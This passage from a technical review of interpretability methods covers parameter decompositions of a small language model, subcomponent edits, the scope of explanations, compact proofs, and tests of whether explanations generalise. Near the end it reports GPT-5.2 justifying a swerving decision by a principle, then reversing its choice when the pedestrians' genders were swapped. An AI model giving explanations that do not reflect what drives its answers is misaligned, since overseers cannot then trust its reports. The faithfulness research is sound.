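- Fix the strength in advance, and test the final list with a stronger attack than the one used to find it.
- Report results at several strengths. If the probability levels off, the exact number of steps matters less.
- State the learning rate as well as the number of steps. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest keeping their product at about 2, so that more steps mean finer adjustments.
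- State which parts the optimiser could change, and whether it had to use the same ablation on many inputs.
- Remove a few listed parts from the intact model, and check that the worst-case test agrees about their importance.

It also helps to report high percentiles alongside the single worst result, because the worst result depends heavily on how long someone searched. According to a formula by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, if a researcher tests 1,049 independent random cases, there is a 95% probability that the sixth-largest error is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. The formula does not apply to ablations that an optimiser has chosen.

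A list that collapses after four steps, as the six did, is very unlikely to be a full account. Surviving four steps is weaker evidence, because the list might still collapse after forty.

### Editing as a test of prediction

If a subcomponent does what its label suggests, a researcher should be able to predict the effect of changing it. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons such as ":)" and ";)". They wanted the model to complete all of them as surprised faces, like ":o", without changing anything else. A simple rule about colons wouldn't work, because colons have many other uses.

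They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, and picked one. The edit keeps v, which determines when the subcomponent is active, and replaces u, which determines its output:

W′ = W − (u + α·e/‖e‖)vᵀ

Here e is the direction that raises the logit of the token "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The original matrix W contains uvᵀ, so the edited subcomponent is −α(e/‖e‖)vᵀ. It has a minus sign because v·x is negative on emoticons for this subcomponent. If v·x is −4 and α is 3, the edited subcomponent adds 12 units in the direction e.

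The edit worked, and the researchers measured its side effects in two ways. They computed the KL divergence between the original and edited models on the 20 tokens before and after each token where the subcomponent matters. This can reveal damage to closely related text, such as the rest of a chat message. They also computed the divergence on all tokens in the dataset where the subcomponent doesn't matter.

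For comparison, they trained LoRA updates on the same matrix to predict "o" after an emoticon's first character while leaving the surrounding tokens alone. With 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the manual edit on nearby tokens but a worse one on the rest of the dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA's trade-off was better on both. The researchers note that the manual edit was the first technique they tried, and that some of its side effects may come from the layer between the edit and the output.

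They also describe the example as "cherry picked". They chose emoticons because a few of the model's subcomponents seemed to be used only for them, so the result is little evidence of how often such an edit would work. The *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, is less careful. It presents the edit as a demonstration that VPD finds "real computational machinery" and doesn't mention how they chose the example. It also describes a subnetwork as the set "required" to predict "her", without explaining that even the list of 150 is incomplete.

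A successful edit supports only the claim that the direction v picks out emoticons. Because the edit overwrites u, it provides no evidence about what the subcomponent originally wrote. A classifier trained to detect emoticons would also supply such a direction, and attaching the same output to it might work just as well. Trying this would be a useful control, for the same reason that Hase and colleagues' edits at other layers were.

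The measure of success is also generous. Bushnaq and colleagues averaged the probability of "o" over tokens where the subcomponent is active, not over a separate list of emoticons. If the subcomponent is inactive on some emoticons and the other five subcomponents handle them, the average excludes those failures. Including them would show whether the edit affects "all emoticons".

### Rescaling a single subcomponent

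An exploratory hackathon project at Goodfire tested a more demanding prediction with the same model and decomposition. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text while preserving its English. Instead of writing a new output direction by hand, the researcher trained only a multiplier s on existing subcomponents:

W′ = W + (s − 1)·uvᵀ

Setting s = 1 leaves the model unchanged, s = 0 removes the subcomponent, and a negative s reverses its effect. Scaling keeps both u and v, so it tests what the subcomponent does as well as when it is active.

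The project began with 16 subcomponents, but most of their labels referred to foreign languages in general. Only one, in the last layer's attention, had a label about German alone. Training the multiplier on that subcomponent alone worked better, and the best solutions made the multiplier negative. With about 4 tokens of German training text, the model's German predictions became as bad as random guessing, while its cross-entropy on English rose by less than 0.1. LoRA updates across all 24 matrices needed 32 tokens to do the same.

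This comparison favours the single multiplier because VPD had already processed German text and someone had used the labels to choose the subcomponent. LoRA had to learn everything from the new examples.

The side effects are more informative, because the training objective protected only English, the researcher having forgotten to include other languages. The single negative multiplier left French and Spanish almost unchanged, while LoRA usually damaged them badly. A LoRA update restricted to the matrix that contains the German subcomponent also damaged them, so choosing the right matrix was not enough to protect them. This is a better control than the emoticon experiment had, and it suggests that the subcomponent does separate German from some other languages.

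But the edit also damaged Italian, which was unexpected given the label. The researcher went back to the texts on which the subcomponent was active and found that it wasn't purely German. The edit had thus exposed a mistake in the label that the automatic description had missed. The project didn't compare the method with edits based on SAE latents, so it is unclear how much of the success depends on splitting weights instead of activations.

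## From the tested prompts to all inputs and outputs

The edit that removed a small model's ability to use German also unexpectedly damaged its Italian. An explanation can easily hold for the tested text and fail on other text. Most of the evidence for concept clusters and parameter subsets comes from a few prompts or one family of sentences, but people usually want to know what a model will do on untested inputs.

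### Local, group-level and global explanations

*Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (Leiter, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2022) sorts explanations by scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as "her" after "The princess lost". A group-level explanation covers a set of similar inputs, such as all those that a classifier wrongly assigns to one class. A global explanation covers how the model works for any input.

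Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, give a formal version. Let f be the function a network computes, and let T be a simpler model, such as a short list of rules. L(T, f, A) measures how badly T matches f on a region A of the inputs, and Ω(T) measures how complex T is. T explains f on A if

L(T, f, A) ≤ (lowest error of any candidate model on A) + ε

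Ω(T) ≤ κ

where ε and κ are limits that someone has to choose. The explanation is local if A contains only the inputs within some distance of a particular one. It is global if A contains every input on which people intend to use the network.

Suppose the best candidate disagrees with the network on 2% of inputs, ε is 3 percentage points and κ is ten rules. A list of eight rules with 4% disagreement counts as an explanation, and a list of seven rules with 9% does not. But if the best candidate disagrees on 40% of inputs, a list with 42% disagreement also counts, so it makes sense to report the error itself as well as the comparison with the best candidate. Distance between inputs is also hard to use for text, because "The princess lost" and "The prince lost" differ by one word but need different pronouns.

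*Explaining Groups of Points in Low-Dimensional Representations* (Plumb, Terhorst and colleagues, 2020) separately measures two ways that group-level explanations can fail. It explains the difference between two groups of cells as one fixed change in gene activity, applied to every cell in the first group. Correctness is the share of changed cells that the model places close to a member of the second group. Coverage is the share of the second group that has a changed cell close to it. If the first group varies much less than the second, correctness can be perfect while coverage is low. Similarly, a circuit can work on every tested sentence about two people but not cover sentences about three.

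### Naming the parts and stating the scope

The scope of an explanation is separate from whether it names anything inside the model. The table gives an example of each combination.

| Inputs covered | No internal parts named | Internal parts named |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt | A ranking of the words in "The princess lost" | The six subcomponents behind "her" |
| A group of prompts | A rule fitted to one type of question | The 26 attention heads for sentences about Mary and John |
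| All inputs | A simple model that imitates the network | A step-by-step account of a tiny transformer |

People often confuse describing a model's internal parts with describing its behavior on all inputs. The evidence for the six pieces of weight matrix comes from a single prompt, but a claim about them may seem to describe the whole model because the same weights are present on every input. Conversely, a rule can predict a model's answers on every input without describing how the model computes them.

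These explanations also need different evidence. Researchers judge a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the network, by how often the two agree. Fossemò and colleagues trained networks on people's preferences among 100 recipes, then used each network's outputs to learn a short logic program that assigns penalties to ingredients and other properties. They measured fidelity by comparing the program's outputs with the network's on a sample of recipe pairs. With 100 recipes there are only 4,950 pairs, so someone could check them all. A language model has far too many possible inputs for that. Even the small model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied accepts up to 512 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,277, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁷ prompts of the maximum length.

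Formal explanations replace the sample with a proof. For example, Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study conditions that every input in a class must meet. A condition φ is a global necessary reason for class c if

for every input x, M(x) = c implies that x satisfies φ

where M is the classifier. If a classifier never approves a loan unless the applicant is male, then being male is a global necessary reason for approval, and it reveals a bias. An empty condition also passes, since every input satisfies it, so the useful reasons are those that as few inputs as possible satisfy.

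One counterexample refutes such a condition, but ruling out all counterexamples can be very hard. Calautti and colleagues show that checking a condition is easy for a single artificial neuron but co-NP-complete for networks with several layers, so no known method is fast on every such network. The networks they study take lists of yes-or-no features as input, which are much simpler than text.

Researchers test explanations of concept clusters and parameter subsets by intervening on the model and measuring how its behavior changes on a sample of inputs. This gives causal evidence that agreement between a surrogate and the model can't provide, but the evidence directly covers only the sampled inputs.

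### Compact proofs

In small models, researchers have used an explanation of a network's internals to prove something about its behavior on all inputs. For *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their explanation is that the head attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it.

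The aim is to prove a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Running the model on every input gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the model works, but using the explanation makes the proof shorter.

For example, the head's output on the input (5, 12, 40, 7) is a weighted average over the four numbers. If the model is right on both (5, 5, 40, 7) and (12, 12, 40, 7), it is also right on the mixture, (5, 12, 40, 7). The proof therefore only needs to check inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. It also assumes the least favourable order, because the explanation implies that order hardly matters.

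These are the results for three kinds of proof, averaged over the 151 models:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check inputs with up to three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof loses less than five percentage points and needs about four million times fewer operations. The third is shorter still because it doesn't check every combination of three numbers. For example, it treats all numbers well below the largest as one case and assumes the most harmful of them is present. It also has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation leaves out.

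Gross and colleagues compare this to ablating the unexplained parts in the worst possible way. Unlike an optimiser's search, a proof can't miss the most harmful setting. But it may allow for combinations of values that no input produces, so the true worst case may be better than the proven bound.

The length of a proof and the tightness of its bound can therefore be used to evaluate an explanation. Gross and colleagues also tried versions of the third proof that treat attention as depending only on a number's size. These versions tended to give tighter bounds for models whose attention came closer to fitting that description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi present compact proofs as a way to evaluate any explanation that traces causes inside a model, whatever method produced it. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applies the idea to networks that learn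 to combine elements of a mathematical group, and uses the bounds to compare a new explanation with an earlier one.

But a loose bound doesn't necessarily mean the explanation is wrong. In one version of the third proof, Gross and colleagues left out a single algebraic trick for bounding sums, and the guaranteed accuracy fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, even though the model and the number of operations were about the same.

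Small errors are a more serious obstacle. When Gross and colleagues approximated three matrices separately instead of approximating their product, the proof had to assume that the three errors combined in the worst way. The resulting bound was useless, although the actual error was small. The problem gets worse with depth. *BlockCert* (2025) gives a formula for the difference between a transformer and a simplified copy of it:

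total error ≤ Σ ε(i) × (product of K(j) for all later blocks j), summed over all blocks i

where ε(i) is the error in block i and K(j) is the most that block j can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose there are 20 blocks, each with an error of 0.01. If no block magnifies differences, the total is at most 0.2. If each can double them, the limit is about 10,500. The bound for TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, also relies on measured errors and on assumptions about magnification that nobody can yet prove for all inputs. It is not a guarantee for every prompt.

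Other researchers prove statements about smaller regions of input space. Hadad and colleagues searched for circuits in image classifiers and required each circuit to match the model for every small change to the chosen images. Circuits that passed a test on sampled images met this standard only 9.5% to 46.5% of the time, depending on the dataset. Circuits chosen by proof always met it and were only slightly larger, but finding one took between 3 and 50 minutes on average instead of less than a second. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove similar statements about attention, such as which tokens get the most attention for all inputs near a given one.

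Proofs can also cover long stretches of arbitrary text if the claim is narrow enough. In *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs*, Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron (2025) developed an algorithm that can prove a given prompt fixes a model's output no matter what text someone adds, up to a certain length. They tested it on a one-layer transformer.

### How much of the output an explanation covers

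Explanations also differ in how much of the output they cover. Gross and colleagues' proofs cover every input, but only whether the model ranks the right number first, not how confident it is or which number it ranks second.

For a language model, the claims become stronger in roughly this order:

- "Her" is more likely than "his".
- "Her" has a probability of 0.586.
- Every token in the vocabulary has the probability that the model gives it.
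- The same is true at every position in the text.

Suppose a model gives "her" a probability of 0.586, "the" 0.314 and "his" 0.100. An explanation that swaps the last two numbers still gets the probability of "her" right. The KL divergence, which compares all the probabilities, reveals the mistake because it is 0.245 instead of 0.

Bushnaq and colleagues' searches on "The princess lost" used only the probability of "her", so even the list of 150 is not meant to explain the model's probabilities for "his" or "the".

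Longer answers add another difficulty, because each token a model produces becomes part of its next input. An explanation of a whole paragraph has to work on prompts that the model creates, and one wrong token may lead to text outside the tested prompts.

### From "princess" to "lady" and "prince"

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried their explanation on two neighbouring prompts. On one of them, "The lady lost", the same six subcomponents at the same positions still predict "her" with a probability of 0.895 when all other subcomponents are off, so the six are not specific to princesses. But the explanation is more fragile on this prompt. When random settings leave the other subcomponents partly on, the probability falls to 0.275, compared with 0.969 on the original prompt.

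The long list for "The prince lost" has 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also on the long "princess" list. The shared subcomponents include the ones that respond to the verb and make a pronoun likely, but not the ones that carry the information that a princess is female. We would hope to see this if the model handles the two sentences in mostly the same way.

The short lists of six subcomponents that are enough for "her" and six that are enough for "his" have no member in common, but this doesn't show that the model uses separate mechanisms for the two sentences. The two verb subcomponents on the short "prince" list are also on the long "princess" list, so the short search just found another sufficient set.

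An overlap of 95 is also hard to interpret without a control. Some subcomponents matter on almost every token, so they would appear on the lists for many unrelated prompts. Comparing the "princess" prompt with a sentence of the same length about something else would show how much of the overlap is specific to pronouns. The three prompts also differ by only one noun, so they are weak evidence about pronouns in general.

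### A lookup table that passes the simple tests

Combining explanations of many single prompts can fail to produce a global explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues use an imaginary decomposition to show how. It has one component for every input x in the dataset, which gives exactly the right output on x and has an importance of 1 on x and 0 on every other input. One last component, which is never important, makes all the components sum to the model's real weights.

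This decomposition reproduces every output and needs only one component per input. But it is a lookup table, which someone could build without examining the model's internals, and it wouldn't work on new inputs.

Suppose a model has a single weight of 2, so it doubles its input, and the dataset contains only the inputs 1 and 3. The lookup table has a component of 2 for the input 1, another component of 2 for the input 3, and a remainder of −2, which add up to the model's weight. On the input 1, using only the first component gives the right answer, 2. But if the component for 3 is also on, the weight becomes 4 and so does the answer. Turning on supposedly unimportant components reveals this error, which testing each component alone would miss.

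### When explanations of single inputs combine

Suppose a set of parts S₁ explains the output on input x₁, and a set S₂ explains the output on x₂. Bushnaq and colleagues' condition for combining them is

f(x₁ | S₁) ≈ f(x₁ | S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂ | S₂) ≈ f(x₂ | S₁ ∪ S₂)

where f(x | S) is the output on x when the model's weights are the sum of the parts in S, and S₁ ∪ S₂ contains every part in either set. In other words, adding the parts for one input must not spoil the output on the other. The lookup table fails because the combined weight is 4.

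VPD is trained for this property, because any part in S₂ but not in S₁ is unimportant on x₁ and should do no harm there at any setting. The condition follows if a decomposition works at every such setting, but not if we only show that S₁ and S₂ each work with everything else off.

In an example from Hadad and colleagues, a toy network receives two bits, x₁ and x₂, and has several parts that each output a bit. The final output is 1 if an odd number of parts output 1, and the complete network always outputs x₂. One part outputs x₂, so it is a correct circuit by itself. A second part outputs x₁, and a third outputs 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. Together, the second and third parts also give x₂, so they form another correct circuit. But all three parts together always give 0, so the combination of the two correct circuits is incorrect.

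Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding parts to a circuit that passes it never makes the circuit fail. They prove that a test is monotonic if it requires the circuit to match the model throughout a range of inputs, while the excluded parts take any values they could have over a range at least as wide. The proof also assumes that mixtures of those values are possible. With a monotonic test, explanations of different inputs can always be combined. However, such a test is hard to run on anything larger than a small image classifier.

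Combining the parts for different prompts has not been shown to work in language models. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know whether their decomposition is robust enough, or how much robustness combining requires. Even if combining works for two prompts, it might fail for many. If the parts for each extra prompt shift some logit by 0.01 in the same direction, the total shift is harmless with two prompts but could reach about 10 with a thousand.

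A modest test would combine the long lists for "princess" and "prince", which together contain 215 subcomponents, counted by position. With only these on, the model should still predict "her" for one prompt and "his" for the other. The same test with dozens of pronoun prompts would be much more convincing. The combined set would have to stay well short of the whole model, though, because a set that included nearly everything would pass automatically.

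Even a successful combination would be an incomplete explanation. Bushnaq and colleagues' graphs show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graphs alone. To do that, researchers would need to describe how subcomponents interact in the network's nonlinear parts, which Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study.

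### Widening a claim step by step

Without a proof, the best option is to widen a claim gradually and test it at each stage. The parts and the pass mark should stay fixed throughout, because a new search for each prompt will usually find something that works. For the pronoun example, the stages could be:

1. Paraphrases. Try "The princess has lost" or "Yesterday the princess lost". The explanation needs a rule for finding the right positions, since "third token" no longer works.
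2. New instances of the task. Change the nouns, verbs and names, and include cases where the explanation predicts a different answer, such as "prince". Also include cases that separate rival explanations. Some circuits for pronouns failed only when both names in a sentence had the same gender.
3. Other text. Run the model on ordinary documents, and check both where the parts matter and what removing them damages. One of the six subcomponents behind "her" is also active in unrelated contexts, so this stage could easily narrow the claim.
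4. Unseen behaviour. Write down what the explanation predicts for new inputs before running the model.

If 300 prompts drawn at random from a group produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the true failure rate in that group is below 1%. This bound doesn't apply to prompts outside the group, or to prompts designed to cause a failure.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, offer a way to score the last stage. They give a predictor, which is another language model, a question, the tested model's answer and a related question. The predictor guesses how the tested model will answer the related question, once without an explanation and once with it. The score is

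(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises a predictor's accuracy from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.06/0.20 = 0.3, meaning the explanation removes 30% of the errors. The score measures only the improvement over 80% because a predictor can often guess the answer without any explanation.

The researchers used this to test 18 language models' explanations of their own answers, so the results don't apply directly to clusters or weights. The scores ranged from 11% to 37%. In one failure, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should swerve. It chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders, it chose to swerve.

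Mayne and colleagues warn against creating related questions by changing only one detail at a time, inserting random words, or moving so far from the original that the predictor needs to know other things about the model. They chose real cases that differed in at most two features. As a useful control, they also compared each model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. For an internal explanation, the equivalent control would be a plausible account written by someone who had seen only the model's outputs.

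Accurate predictions on new inputs don't prove that the parts named in an explanation are responsible for the model's behavior. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) counts an explanation as successful if new observations don't contradict the reader's understanding, even if the explanation doesn't correctly describe the model's internals. A claim about a cluster or a set of weights must describe the internals correctly, so testing it requires ablating or swapping those parts on at least some of the new inputs, as well as making predictions.

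When a prediction fails, Jacovi and colleagues recommend revising the explanation and continuing to look for contradictions. For a claim about internal parts, revising might mean restricting the claim to singular nouns or adding the subcomponents that handle the failed cases. The revised claim needs to be tested on new prompts, because it was made to fit the old ones.
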